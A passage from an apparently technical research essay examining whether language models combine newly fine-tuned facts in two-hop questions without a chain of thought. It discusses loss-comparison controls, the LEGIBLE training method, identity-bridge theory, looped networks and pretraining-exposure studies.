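Another common mistake, naming the bridge entity itself, is easier to read as half-finished reasoning. It made up 25% to 56% of the fine-tuned models' errors. For example, after the origin of the band The Fireballs had been changed to England, Qwen2.5 was asked for the head of state of the band's country of origin and answered "England". The comparison of losses would miss this. If a model gave "Hay" a probability of 0.9 after the question about Russ's spouse and spread the rest evenly over the 243 cities, both losses would be 7.80. Restricting the output to cities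 would lower both to 5.49 and remove the extra loss that came from favoring "Hay". An experimenter can look for this mistake by comparing the loss on the name of each person's own spouse with the loss on the name of someone else's.

### Training the model to represent the bridge

Shi also built a training method, LEGIBLE, that puts the new entity where the second lookup needs it. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

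total loss = language-modelling loss + 3 × (read term + keep term)

The read term compares the state of the model in training at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" with the original model's state for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". It is the squared distance between the two states, divided by the squared length of the original model's state. The keep term keeps the states for a few other people unchanged, so that learning about one person doesn't change everyone's citizenship. Training includes no two-hop questions.

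With this method, accuracy on the 213 questions rose from 30% to between 62% and 71% across the three models. The scoring accepted answers that named the bridge entity first, which is a short chain of thought. Under a stricter rule that excluded them, Qwen2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE and 15% with ordinary fine-tuning.

He then used the semi-synthetic questions of Balesni and colleagues, in which invented people have ties to real things, such as the bridge where someone works. He also tried their two auxiliary losses at the same layer and token as his own:

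| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the loss based on input words | 17% | 11% |
| With the logit-lens loss | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Second fact alone, with the real thing named | 67% | 66% |

The 1,380 questions concern people who don't exist, so the models had no older facts about them to use instead. Outdated facts therefore can't be the only reason fine-tuned knowledge is hard to use. Llama's accuracy barely changes (47%) when answers that name the bridge entity don't count.

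The result also affects how much we can conclude from the failed auxiliary losses. Those losses trained the model to represent the bridge entity as a word to produce or as a word it takes in. LEGIBLE trains it to represent the entity as the middle layers do after reading about it, and only that version helped much. The logit lens may also have been a poor tool for finding the bridge entity. Shi tested Qwen2.5 on 1,302 facts it knew about who wrote a work. Just before the model names the author, the lens ranked the author among its top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. In two-hop questions that describe the author without naming them, it did so for at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the model answered 27% of these two-hop questions correctly, so it can answer even when the lens doesn't detect the bridge entity.

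But LEGIBLE has an easier task than the auxiliary losses had in the original experiment, because it trains the state for each person whose facts will be in the test. Balesni and colleagues trained the state for some people and tested whether the model would then do the same for others. Shi found no sign of that kind of transfer either. When he rewrote 120 facts of one type, the model's accuracy on other facts of that type hardly changed (54% before and 56% after). A correction that he fitted to the states for half of the authors did nothing for the other half. The extra loss of Dai and colleagues, which also works fact by fact, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in his tests (23% against 30% on Qwen2.5 and 11% against 30% on Llama 3). So even fact-by-fact training doesn't reliably help when the data change.

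Shi's results show that a low score after ordinary fine-tuning can come from how the model stores the first fact. They don't show that the same repair would work for Russ and Hay, because the second facts in his tests were all real ones from pretraining, while the model learned Hay's birthplace in fine-tuning too. They also don't show that a model with equal losses has an intact second hop, because Shi didn't report the loss on shuffled answers.

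A patch could test the second of these. The experimenter would take the fine-tuned Llama's state for "Hay" in a neutral sentence, write it over the state at "Russ's spouse" in the two-hop question, and do the same for the other 242 couples. If the loss on correct answers then fell well below the loss on shuffled answers, the model could look up a birthplace once it had the right person, and its failure would be in getting from Russ to a usable representation of Hay. If the losses stayed equal, the second lookup might also be failing, or the patch might have put Hay's state in the wrong layer.

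## Does a lower loss on correct answers prove latent reasoning?

A lower loss on correct answers than on shuffled ones shows that a model links particular questions to their answers. This is good evidence of latent reasoning only if a model that doesn't reason would be unlikely to produce the same result.

Balesni and colleagues trained some models on both facts in the same document, and these models had a lower loss on correct answers than on shuffled ones. That makes them the closest thing to the control that the argument from equal losses lacks, but they can serve as that control only if they were reasoning.

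### Both facts in one document

For this experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama as before, except that each training document contained both facts about a couple, always with the marriage before the birthplace. The model answered some of the held-out two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps, and the researchers list this result among their findings as a success at combining new facts.

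Inventing the facts keeps a model from learning the answer in pretraining, but here Llama could learn it from the fine-tuning documents. Every document about Russ mentioned Showing soon afterwards, so Llama could learn to expect Showing after Russ without using the marriage. Balesni and colleagues similarly speculate that these documents let a model predict the city directly from the person, but only if the city comes after the person, because of the Reversal Curse.

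One control would be to put the birthplace before the marriage in the documents. A model could still learn both facts, but no city would follow Russ's name. If the loss gap remained, it would be much harder to explain as an association between Russ and Showing.

The researchers tried to make the task harder by putting other information between the two facts. In one version they added details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, and Llama did about as well as before. These details don't make an association any harder to learn, because Showing is still the only city in the document.

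In another version they added facts about other couples. A document with three other couples first states who married whom, then where each spouse was born:

| Person | Spouse | Spouse's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin | Ha | Active |
| Russ | Hay | Showing |
| View | Walking | Nobody |
| Just | Knight | Crystal |

Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss on correct answers was still lower than on random ones (the paper's main text calls this "above chance-level", meaning better than chance). Balesni and colleagues took the lower loss as a sign that the model still learns some two-hop reasoning from such documents.

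They also tested Llama without fine-tuning by putting the facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with the facts about ten other couples. Llama again answered some questions correctly. This task is easier because the model can attend to both facts in the text instead of recalling them. But guessing among the 11 cities in the prompt would succeed 9% of the time, so non-zero accuracy alone doesn't show that the model followed the chain from Russ to Hay to Showing.

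### Guessing among the cities in the document

A commenter on the 2025 post made a similar objection to the fine-tuning results, arguing that the model might simply associate each person with every city in the document.

Suppose a model remembers which four cities appeared with Russ but not which city belongs to whom. It gives each city a probability of 0.25, so it gets a quarter of the questions right and has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. When a test has 243 different cities, the average loss on answers shuffled across the whole test is at least 5.49 nats. The loss gap is therefore at least 4.1 nats, even though the model hasn't combined any facts.

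A weaker association could explain the result with ten other couples. If mentioning Russ only tripled the probability of each of the 11 cities in his document, relative to the other cities, the gap would be about 1.05 nats. But if the model's log-probabilities otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 2 nats, as assumed earlier, the model would rank the right city first on only three or four of the 243 questions. Its loss would be clearly better than chance, even though its accuracy would be hard to tell from chance.

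Shuffling answers only among questions from the same document removes this effect. The questions about the four people Virgin, Russ, View and Just would then swap only the four cities Active, Showing, Nobody and Crystal. A model that associates all four people with all four cities has the same average loss however they are paired. This holds even if the model prefers some of the cities, as long as its preferences are the same for all four people.

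We can compare the two ways of shuffling using a hypothetical set of 240 questions drawn from 60 documents, with four couples in each document. One model guesses uniformly among all 240 cities. Another gives a probability of 0.24 to each of the four cities in the right document. A third gives 0.48 to the correct city and 0.16 to each of the other three in the document. The last two models spread the remaining 0.04 evenly over the other 236 cities.

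| Model | Accuracy | Correct loss | Gap when shuffling the whole test | Gap when shuffling within documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all cities | 0.4% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses among the document's cities | 25% | 1.43 | 7.13 | 0 |
| Favours the correct city in the document | 100% | 0.73 | 7.83 | 0.82 |

The ordinary comparison hardly distinguishes the last two models, because over 90% of the third model's gap comes from knowing which cities were in the document. Shuffling within documents isolates the part of the gap that depends on knowing which city belongs to whom.

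This control can't be used for documents about a single couple, because each mentions only one city, so there is nothing to swap it with. Those results could therefore reflect either reasoning or an association between a person and a city.

### Is 25% the right baseline?

One of the paper's authors sympathized with the view that success with same-document facts "probably doesn't count as true reasoning". The author also wished they had compared the results with guessing among the names in the document.

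The commenter then reran the version with three other couples. Accuracy was about 25% with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), compared with the paper's average of about 5% over three seeds. This made the commenter much more confident that the model was reasoning, but a model guessing among the four cities would also score 25%.

The commenter also suggested that 25% might be too high a baseline, because the model may not always remember the right document. If it remembers the document for only one question in five and then guesses among the four cities, it scores 5%. So neither a score of 5% nor a score of 25% is enough to tell whether the model is reasoning.

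It would help to look at the wrong answers, as the commenter proposed. A score of 25% on 243 questions means about 61 correct answers and 182 wrong ones. If the model is guessing among the document's cities, nearly all 182 wrong answers should name one of the other three cities in the document. If its mistakes are scattered at random over the wrong cities, only about two should name one of those three. The second pattern would show that the model has linked Russ to Showing in particular, though not how it did so.

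The difference between 5% and 25% also shows how much results can depend on the seed, and the author confirmed that the variance was high. Both suspected that training can build up either a mechanism for two-hop reasoning or one for memorising, and that the dominant mechanism may vary between runs.

If so, an average over a few seeds can be misleading. An average of 5% over three runs might mean that all three scored 5%, or that one scored 15% and the others zero. Variation between seeds would also weaken the evidence from equal losses, since Llama's result in the main experiment comes from three runs. If one run in five learned to combine the facts, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the three did.

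### Other links that survive the shuffle

A positive gap within documents could also come from something other than the marriages. In the published example, the birthplaces come in the same order as the marriages, so a model could learn that the second person goes with the second city. Randomizing the order of the birthplaces in each document would prevent this.

The choice of which couples share a document matters more. Each couple's facts appear in 30 wordings. If the same four couples always share a document, Russ appears equally often with all four cities. If the experimenter instead draws new couples to join Russ's for each wording, Russ appears 30 times with the correct city, Showing, but less than once on average with any particular wrong city.

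A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give Showing a probability of 0.25, because it is one of four cities in each document. Every other city would have a much lower probability, so the model would rank Showing first. Its loss would be 1.39 nats, the same as with fixed companions, but its accuracy would be close to 100% instead of 25%. Balesni and colleagues describe the other couples as random, which fits either design. If they drew new couples for each document, even an accuracy well above 25% could come from association.

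A more direct control would break the chain and leave everything else in place. The document would still state that Russ is married to Hay and still mention Showing, but as the birthplace of someone who isn't married to anyone in the document. If Russ raises the probability of Showing as much as before, the marriage wasn't contributing to the increase.

### A link that forms without a shared document

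The person and the city appeared together in the same-document experiments, but in *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) produced a direct link between a subject and an answer that never appeared together. They trained small models on abstract symbols. In terms of the running example, the training data state that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay's birthplace is Showing, but include no two-hop questions. Models trained on this data alone failed the two-hop test. When Lin and colleagues added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that the input "Hay" gives the output "Hay", the models began to answer two-hop questions.

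Their simplest model can't look up a second fact after the first. It is a single layer that holds a row of scores for every input token, with one score for each possible output, and it adds up the rows for the tokens in the question:

score of Showing = score from "Russ" + score from "spouse" + score from "birthplace"

The rows for "spouse" and "birthplace" are the same whoever the question is about, and they raise the scores of cities in general. Only the row for "Russ" can raise the score of Showing specifically for questions about Russ, so a correct answer has to come from a direct link between Russ and Showing.

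No training example contains this link. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the tendency of gradient-based training to favour tables of scores with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values). Such tables often have the same pattern in several rows.

A table with two rows, for Russ and Hay, shows why the trivial examples matter. If each trained link needs a score of 1, we can compare the norm when the untrained link from Russ to Showing is 0 with the norm when it is 1.

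| Training | Russ to Hay | Hay to Hay | Hay to Showing | Russ to Showing (untrained) | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without identity examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Without identity examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| With identity examples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |
| With identity examples | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

Adding the untrained link increases the norm unless the identity examples are included, in which case it makes Russ's row identical to Hay's and so reduces the norm. The model assigns Hay's birthplace to Russ because it has learned to treat the two names alike.

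### What the two theorems prove

Lin and colleagues prove two theorems about the full table of scores, assuming training reaches the smallest-norm solution. With identity examples and enough entities, the correct answer to every held-out two-hop question scores higher than any alternative. Without identity examples, at least one alternative always scores higher than the correct answer.

The second theorem doesn't by itself imply equal losses. In the proof, the bridge entity outscores the correct answer, so the model answers "Hay" when asked for a city. The model could still give the correct city, Showing, a higher score than the other cities, which would produce a positive loss gap.

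The result about preferences comes from the symmetry in the proof. The training data treat all couples alike, so renaming the couples turns one best solution into another. Averaging over all the renamings gives a solution in which a single number describes how much each person favours the correct city over the others. Lin and colleagues explain that, without identity examples, people end up with no preference for their true answers, so correct and shuffled answers have the same loss.

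Their appendix gives a slightly different solution, in which the correct city scores 1/(n − 1) below every other city when there are n couples. That would make the loss gap −1/n, or −0.004 nats for 243 couples, which is too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero. But this solution violates their condition that every trained answer must score at least 1 above all the alternatives. After the question "Who is Russ's spouse?", Hay scores slightly less than 1 above the wrong cities. Enforcing the condition makes the preference for the correct city exactly zero.

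The theorems describe an ideal solution that training isn't guaranteed to reach, though the simple model's learned scores closely matched it. Without identity examples, the scores it learned for each person carried little information about the correct answer.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (*Feature Resemblance*, 2026) prove a similar result for a simplified transformer block with a trainable attention layer. When trained with identity examples, the block answers every two-hop question correctly, and without them it does no better than guessing. They also trained GPT-2 on data of this kind, and it correctly answered 99.7% of the two-hop questions with identity examples and none without them.

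They measured how similar the model's internal representations of the first entity and the bridge entity were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.96 with identity examples and 0.02 without them. This supports the idea that the model answers correctly by making its representation of Russ resemble its representation of Hay.

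### When one person has several relations

A direct link from Russ to Showing doesn't record which relation it came from. If asked where Russ was born, the simple model would rank Showing highest among the cities, because removing the word "spouse" doesn't change which city scores highest in Russ's row. The two-hop test of Xu and colleagues uses prompts of this kind, which contain the first entity and the second relation but not the first relation. In the running example, the model has to answer "Showing" when it sees only "Russ" and "birthplace".

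This limits accuracy when each person has several relations. Suppose Russ has a spouse, a boss, a teacher and a neighbour, each born in a different city. A model with direct links from Russ to all four cities can't determine which city answers the question, so it gets about a quarter of such questions right, or about 1/C with C relations.

Lin and colleagues found that both the simple model and a standard GPT-2 became less accurate as the number of relations increased. A GPT-2 that started training with smaller random weights lost less accuracy and scored above 1/C. Its internal states after a person and a relation were also closer to its states for the matching bridge entity. They conclude that to handle several relations, models must use information about the bridge entity as well as a shared memory of this kind.

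Experimenters could use this to improve the shuffled comparison. For example, if a test asks where Russ's spouse, boss, teacher and neighbour were born, they can shuffle the four answers among those four questions. If the model had only learned to link Russ directly to all four cities, the gap would be zero. A positive gap would mean the model had used the relation in the question, as it must to identify the right person.

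The main experiment of Balesni and colleagues doesn't allow this control because it gives each person only one such relation, a spouse. Having only one relation is also the easiest case for a direct link. If Llama's loss had been lower on the correct answers, the comparison couldn't have ruled out a direct link.

### Signs of direct links in larger models

Lin and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in pretrained language models, using two-hop questions about real facts. They fine-tuned the models on one-hop facts and excluded the test's bridge entities from any two-hop training. They then gave the models prompts with the first relation removed, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the author, the bridge entity.

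After fine-tuning, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability even on these incomplete prompts. The increase was small for two-hop questions the models still got wrong and larger for those they answered correctly. Lin and colleagues report a similar association between subject and answer on another dataset, MuSiQue. They take this as evidence that success depends on strengthening the direct link.

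The evidence is weaker than in the small models. A novel has no birthplace, so a model may read the incomplete prompt as being about the author and identify the author internally before it produces a city. The researchers also grouped the questions by whether the model answered them correctly after fine-tuning. Anything that raised the probability of the right city, including better two-step reasoning, could have raised it for both the full and the incomplete prompts.

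It is also unclear how far identity examples explain failures in larger models. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides similar examples, because models often have to restate text. They found that the OLMo models could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities, and that adding explicit identity examples to fine-tuning did not significantly improve accuracy. But Llama can presumably repeat the word "Hay" too, and it still had equal losses in the main experiment, so being able to copy a name is not enough to connect two newly learned facts about it.

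### Does a direct link count as latent reasoning?

The case for counting this as latent reasoning is strongest for the identity bridge. Russ and Showing never appear together in the training data, so the models can't have memorised the pair. They favour Showing because they have learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Changing either fact in training would have changed the answer. The models have combined two facts without writing out the steps, although they did so during training, before anyone asked the question.

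Xu and colleagues describe this as a form of analogical reasoning, in which one infers that two things that share some properties probably share another. The identity example gives Hay the same output as the question about Russ's spouse, and this shared property lets the model transfer Hay's birthplace to Russ. Xu and colleagues count the transfer as a success whether or not the conclusion is true.

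By contrast, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, treats direct associations between subject and answer as shortcuts that bypass genuine reasoning. In research it reviews, genuine implicit reasoning coincided with an internal representation of the bridge entity, and accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed the shortcuts. The confusion over Russ's birthplace supports this view. People don't usually share a birthplace with their spouse, so a model that transfers Hay's birthplace to Russ has not correctly inferred what the marriage implies.

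The identity bridge satisfies claim (a), that the answers reflect the right combination of facts, at least when each person has only one relation. It doesn't satisfy claim (b), because the simple model computes no intermediate step when it answers. The association with cities in the same document satisfies neither claim, since it would be just as strong if Russ and Hay had never married.

We can't tell from the loss whether a model uses a direct link or two successive lookups, and Liu and colleagues leave open which method language models use. Patching can help distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues used it on the eight-layer transformers described earlier, with two-hop questions from the training data. They replaced the internal state for the bridge entity with a state for the same entity taken from a different one-hop fact. They also changed the second relation, so that the model couldn't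 succeed by reusing an answer it had already computed.

Early in training, the replacement usually led to a wrong answer. It began to lead to correct answers as the models learned to answer new two-hop questions. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the models needed that state to answer. The models therefore used the bridge entity as an intermediate step.

A version of this test for Russ would replace the state for Hay with the state for Ha, who was born in Active. A model that looks up the birthplace of whoever is in that position should switch its answer to Active. If the model instead has a direct link from Russ to Showing, it should keep answering Showing.

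The two mechanisms also respond differently to new information. Suppose further training teaches the model that Hay was actually born in Crystal. A model that looks up Hay each time can use the correction straight away, but one with a direct link may keep answering "Showing" until training changes that link too.

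## Does the result hold for other facts, other training and larger models?

The two models with equal losses, Llama (8 billion parameters) and Qwen (7 billion), learned both facts of each pair in one short round of fine-tuning. Language models usually learn facts in pretraining or read them in a prompt, and the strongest models are much more capable than these two. Any of these differences could change the result. Replacing one of the two invented facts with a real one did change it.

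### One invented fact and one real one

In their semi-synthetic experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first fact of each pair and relied on pretraining for the second. For example, the model learned that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person. Pretraining had already taught it that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked the model who created Nadia's favourite language, without letting it write any steps.

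They built 17 datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real things of one kind, and trained separate models on each dataset with three random seeds. The test had 63 types of question. On average, the models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. That is a little under a third of the roughly 65% that a model needing both facts to answer could have reached.

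The correct loss also fell well below the shuffled loss. This supplies much of the control that the argument from equal losses lacked, because it shows that the comparison can register combined facts in the same Llama model. It is a better control than the models trained on both facts in one document, since no fine-tuning document linked Nadia to Odersky. (The model could still have formed a direct link between them, as the small models with identity examples did.)

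Balesni and colleagues write that shortcuts can't produce above-chance results here, which seems right for their Scala example but not for the one in which Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country from her name. In Shi's tests, Llama 3 answered 8% of these questions correctly before it had learned any of the invented facts, so only accuracy above 8% requires those facts.

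### How the gap varies between kinds of question

Balesni and colleagues also plotted accuracy and the loss gap separately for each type of bridge entity and each type of answer, and both measures varied substantially. Some of this variation may be noise, because each dataset has so few people. With 20 people and the spread of 2 nats assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap is 0.45 nats, and a test would reliably detect only gaps above about 1.25 nats. Even in a category with no visible gap, the model could therefore assign correct answers three times the probability of shuffled ones.

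The overall result is much more secure because the 17 datasets together include about 340 people. Even if all the questions about one person count as a single observation, the standard error falls to about 0.11 nats.

The main experiment used only one kind of question, about the city where someone's spouse was born. If the gap depends on the kind of question, equal losses for spouses and cities are weak evidence about other relations. An average over many kinds could also hide a few on which the model does well.

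### Why would one real fact help?

The paper describes the contrast as surprising and does not explain it. The cause is probably not that a model represents facts from fine-tuning differently from facts it learned in pretraining, because then it should also struggle to combine one fact of each kind.

In preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for the difference either. The semi-synthetic models' fine-tuning data was also less helpful, because it included no two-hop examples, whereas Llama's included 13,500 direct answers in the main experiment. Balesni and colleagues don't report testing the effect of the number of new facts, which was about 20 per model here and 1,386 in the main experiment.

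The small networks of Zhang and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, since they could use a second fact only if it had already been the second half of a two-hop example. The researchers trained them on 40,000 one-hop facts about 2,000 abstract entities. They used 95% of these facts to build 273,600 two-hop training examples and showed the other 5% only on their own. They then tested new combinations of both groups:

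| Facts already used in two-hop training examples | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Perfect | 100% |
| Only the second fact | Clear improvement, late in training | 97% |
| Only the first fact | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

Nadia and Scala resemble the second row. Nadia is new to the model, but pretraining texts must often have referred to Scala indirectly, for example as the language of some project, and then given information about it. Russ and Hay belong in the last row, because Hay's birthplace never appeared in a two-hop example. On this account, we would expect the same network to succeed in the semi-synthetic case and fail in the fully synthetic one.

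An experimenter could test this by reversing the order of the real and the invented fact. They could teach Llama that Martin Odersky's favourite city is Showing, then ask for the favourite city of Scala's creator. The first fact, that Odersky created Scala, is real and the second is invented, as in the third row. If Llama behaves like the small networks, it should fail and the two losses should be nearly equal.

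### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues found in patching tests that the network began to answer new two-hop questions as its internal states for an entity became interchangeable, regardless of which fact they came from. The states became interchangeable first for facts that had appeared in two-hop examples. They became interchangeable later for the other facts, when the network also began to answer questions in which only the first fact had not appeared in a two-hop example.

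Interchangeable states were not enough when the model had never used the second fact in a two-hop question. The researchers found that after a one-hop question, the network had already formed the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear calculation could reproduce what the remaining layers did with it. So to learn where Hay was born, the upper layers only have to pass "Showing" on to the output. To answer the two-hop question, they would have to look up the birthplace from a representation of Hay, which one-hop training doesn't teach them to do.

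The looped network in the table avoids this by running its input through the same layers twice. If the first pass produces a representation that resembles the word "Hay", the layers that learned to look up Hay's birthplace from that word can do so on the second pass. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped networks still answered 62% to 66% of questions where neither fact had appeared in a two-hop example. Llama and Qwen don't loop, so these results show what a different design could do with the same facts.

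### Does every person need two-hop examples?

The same limit appears when the training data are ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of all of them. For some people, whom I will call "exposed", the pretraining data also included two-hop statements, such as when the person's friend was born.

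The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the rest and on people who had appeared only in biographies.

| Two-hop material in pretraining | One-hop accuracy, unexposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 89% | 2% | 2% |
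| Sentences that leave the friend out | 75% | 54% | 1% |
| Database-style triples that leave the friend out | 40% | 71% | 1% |
| All of these, plus triples that name the friend | 82% | 76% | 1% |

Two-hop statements helped only with the people they were about. Statements that named the friend did not help on their own, which suggests that the written-out answers in Balesni and colleagues' training data may not have helped Llama answer directly either.

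In some rows, the models had also forgotten many one-hop facts about the unexposed people, which could explain part of the failure. A Llama-style model of similar size gives a cleaner comparison. After training with the triples that leave the friend out, it recalled 99% of the one-hop facts about unexposed people but correctly answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about them.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that pretraining must include people in two-hop contexts before a model can combine facts about them. Their design can't separate the effect of exposure for the person in the question from its effect for the friend, because unexposed people had only unexposed friends. It therefore has no case like Nadia and Scala, where only the first half is new. They also measured exact answers rather than loss, so the models may have given correct answers a slightly higher probability that the test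 didn't detect.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes a way around the limit in a small GPT-2-like model. The training data had the same division, with two-hop examples for 95% of the facts and none for the other 5%. Venuto and Venuto added a second copy of every one-hop fact, with a meaningless placeholder token that moved the fact to where the second half of a two-hop question would be. The model eventually answered two-hop questions about the held-out 5% almost perfectly.

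Leaving out any part of this treatment made the model do worse. When only the held-out facts had the extra copies, the model failed on them. When only some of the held-out facts had copies, it succeeded partially, and without any two-hop examples it failed on everything. The held-out facts apparently had to share a format with facts the model had already learned to combine. The method depends on a rigid format in which every fact has the same length, so it may not transfer to English sentences. But it shows that a standard transformer can combine facts that appeared only separately in training, and that its failure to do so can come from how the training data present them.

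An experimenter could make Hay the boss of someone in the training set as well as of Russ, and train the model on the question of where that other person's boss was born. The model would then have used Hay's birthplace as a second fact, but would still never have seen a question or document linking Russ to Showing. If the correct loss for Russ now fell below the shuffled loss, the losses in the original experiment would have been equal largely because no training question had used Hay's birthplace in this way.

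### Storing each fact twice

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) measures how much information transformers of different sizes can store. Earlier work had put their capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. The amount of two-hop data the models could learn fitted the hypothesis that they have to store each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if they write out the steps. Some very small models got stuck memorising the two-hop answers one by one, even though combining facts would have worked better.

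According to *DiscoLoop* (2026), a fact that can be used in either lookup needs one copy in the earlier layers and another in the later layers, because the second lookup happens in the later layers.

Lack of space can't explain Llama's failure. Specifying one name out of 693 takes about 9.4 bits, so all 1,386 invented facts take about 13,000 bits, and a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 16 billion. Llama had plenty of room for second copies, but training did little to encourage them, because a single copy of Hay's birthplace was enough to answer every training question about it. A copy in the later layers isn't sufficient either, since Balesni and colleagues deliberately put the birthplaces there and the loss stayed close to chance.

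### The ratio of two-hop to one-hop facts

Much of this work follows a 2024 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues, *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners*. Grokking happens when a network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised its training data. The study found that small transformers can learn to combine facts through grokking if the training data contain enough two-hop facts for each one-hop fact. Zhang and colleagues chose a ratio of 7.2 as an intermediate value that allows this, and Venuto and Venuto used 12.6.

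In the main experiment of Balesni and colleagues, the 450 couples with two-hop training supplied 450 two-hop facts and 900 one-hop facts, a ratio of 0.5. The 30 wordings don't change this ratio, because they multiply both kinds of fact equally, and adding couples wouldn't change it either. As long as Hay has one spouse and one birthplace, Hay can be the bridge in only one two-hop fact. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, each entity has 20 facts leading out of it and about 20 leading in, so it can be the bridge in about 400 combinations. Raising the ratio would require a more connected set of invented people, with bosses, neighbours and employers as well as spouses.

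The main experiment also made only one pass through the training data. The small networks are often trained for hundreds or thousands of passes, and they may learn to combine facts only near the end. Equal losses after one pass don't rule out that Llama would learn this with longer training. But longer training didn't help standard networks when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, so it probably wouldn't have been enough for the held-out couples.

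### An ability that appears and then fades

Training for longer can also make things worse. Zhang and Chen trained small models on two separate sets of 500 entities and gave them two-hop examples about only one set, to test whether they would learn to answer two-hop questions about the other. A standard eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly.

They then designed looped models, called Baton, which pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. When the training loss covered only the answers, the variant they studied most closely ended with an average accuracy of 99%. When the loss covered every token, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, with final accuracies ranging from 14% to 86% across six random seeds.

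The usual checks would not have revealed the decline. The models still recalled all the one-hop facts about these entities, and in nearly every run they still identified the bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. They got worse at the second hop, and only for the entities without two-hop examples. Zhang and Chen traced much of the decline to training targets other than the answer in the two-hop sentences, but could not explain how those targets cause it.

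An experimenter who tests only the final model could therefore mistake an ability that has faded for one that never developed. Balesni and colleagues avoided this mistake within their single pass by comparing the losses throughout training. The two curves never separated. Anyone who extends the experiment to many passes should make the same comparison.

### Facts learned in pretraining

Tests on real facts avoid effects specific to fine-tuning, but they have to rule out memorised answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. One type of question was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They also removed questions that a model could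 answer without the person's name, and counted only those for which the model could give each of the two facts separately.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly when it answered directly and 92.8% with a chain of thought. The direct score is low mostly because the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the dataset's 7,232 questions. GPT-4o directly answered 5.7% of those correctly, compared with 84.5% of the questions in which the bridge entity was a country. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% for years and 82.6% for countries. If the dataset had contained equal numbers of year and country questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%.

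Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because pretraining texts more often combine facts about them. This fits the results from small networks, which can combine two facts only if the second has already appeared in a two-hop example. Texts often name a country as someone's birthplace or a university's location and then say something else about the country. They rarely give a person's birth year and then say who won a prize that year.

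The search couldn't cover all of GPT-4o's training data. But the developers of OLMo 7B, a much smaller model, published its pretraining data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 suitable questions, the model answered 13 correctly at some point in pretraining, and for 12 of those it had learned the two facts first. These cases are few, but they show that pretraining can produce some latent reasoning without fine-tuning or special two-hop examples.

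### Facts given in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* reports a very simple test that puts the facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall them. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more and states whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

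The study trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. All of them almost always repeated a birth year stated directly in the prompt. On the two-hop question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. A score of 50% is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could also get it by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two.

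The way fine-tuning stores facts can't be the cause here, because the models didn't have to store any. Scale and training may be part of the cause. These were base models, pretrained on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B, with no training afterwards. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a similar task, in which the prompt contained a complete table of possible answers for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

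### Larger and newer models

The same difference shows up with facts from pretraining. The questions that joined real facts in unlikely combinations, such as the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, gave these results without a chain of thought:

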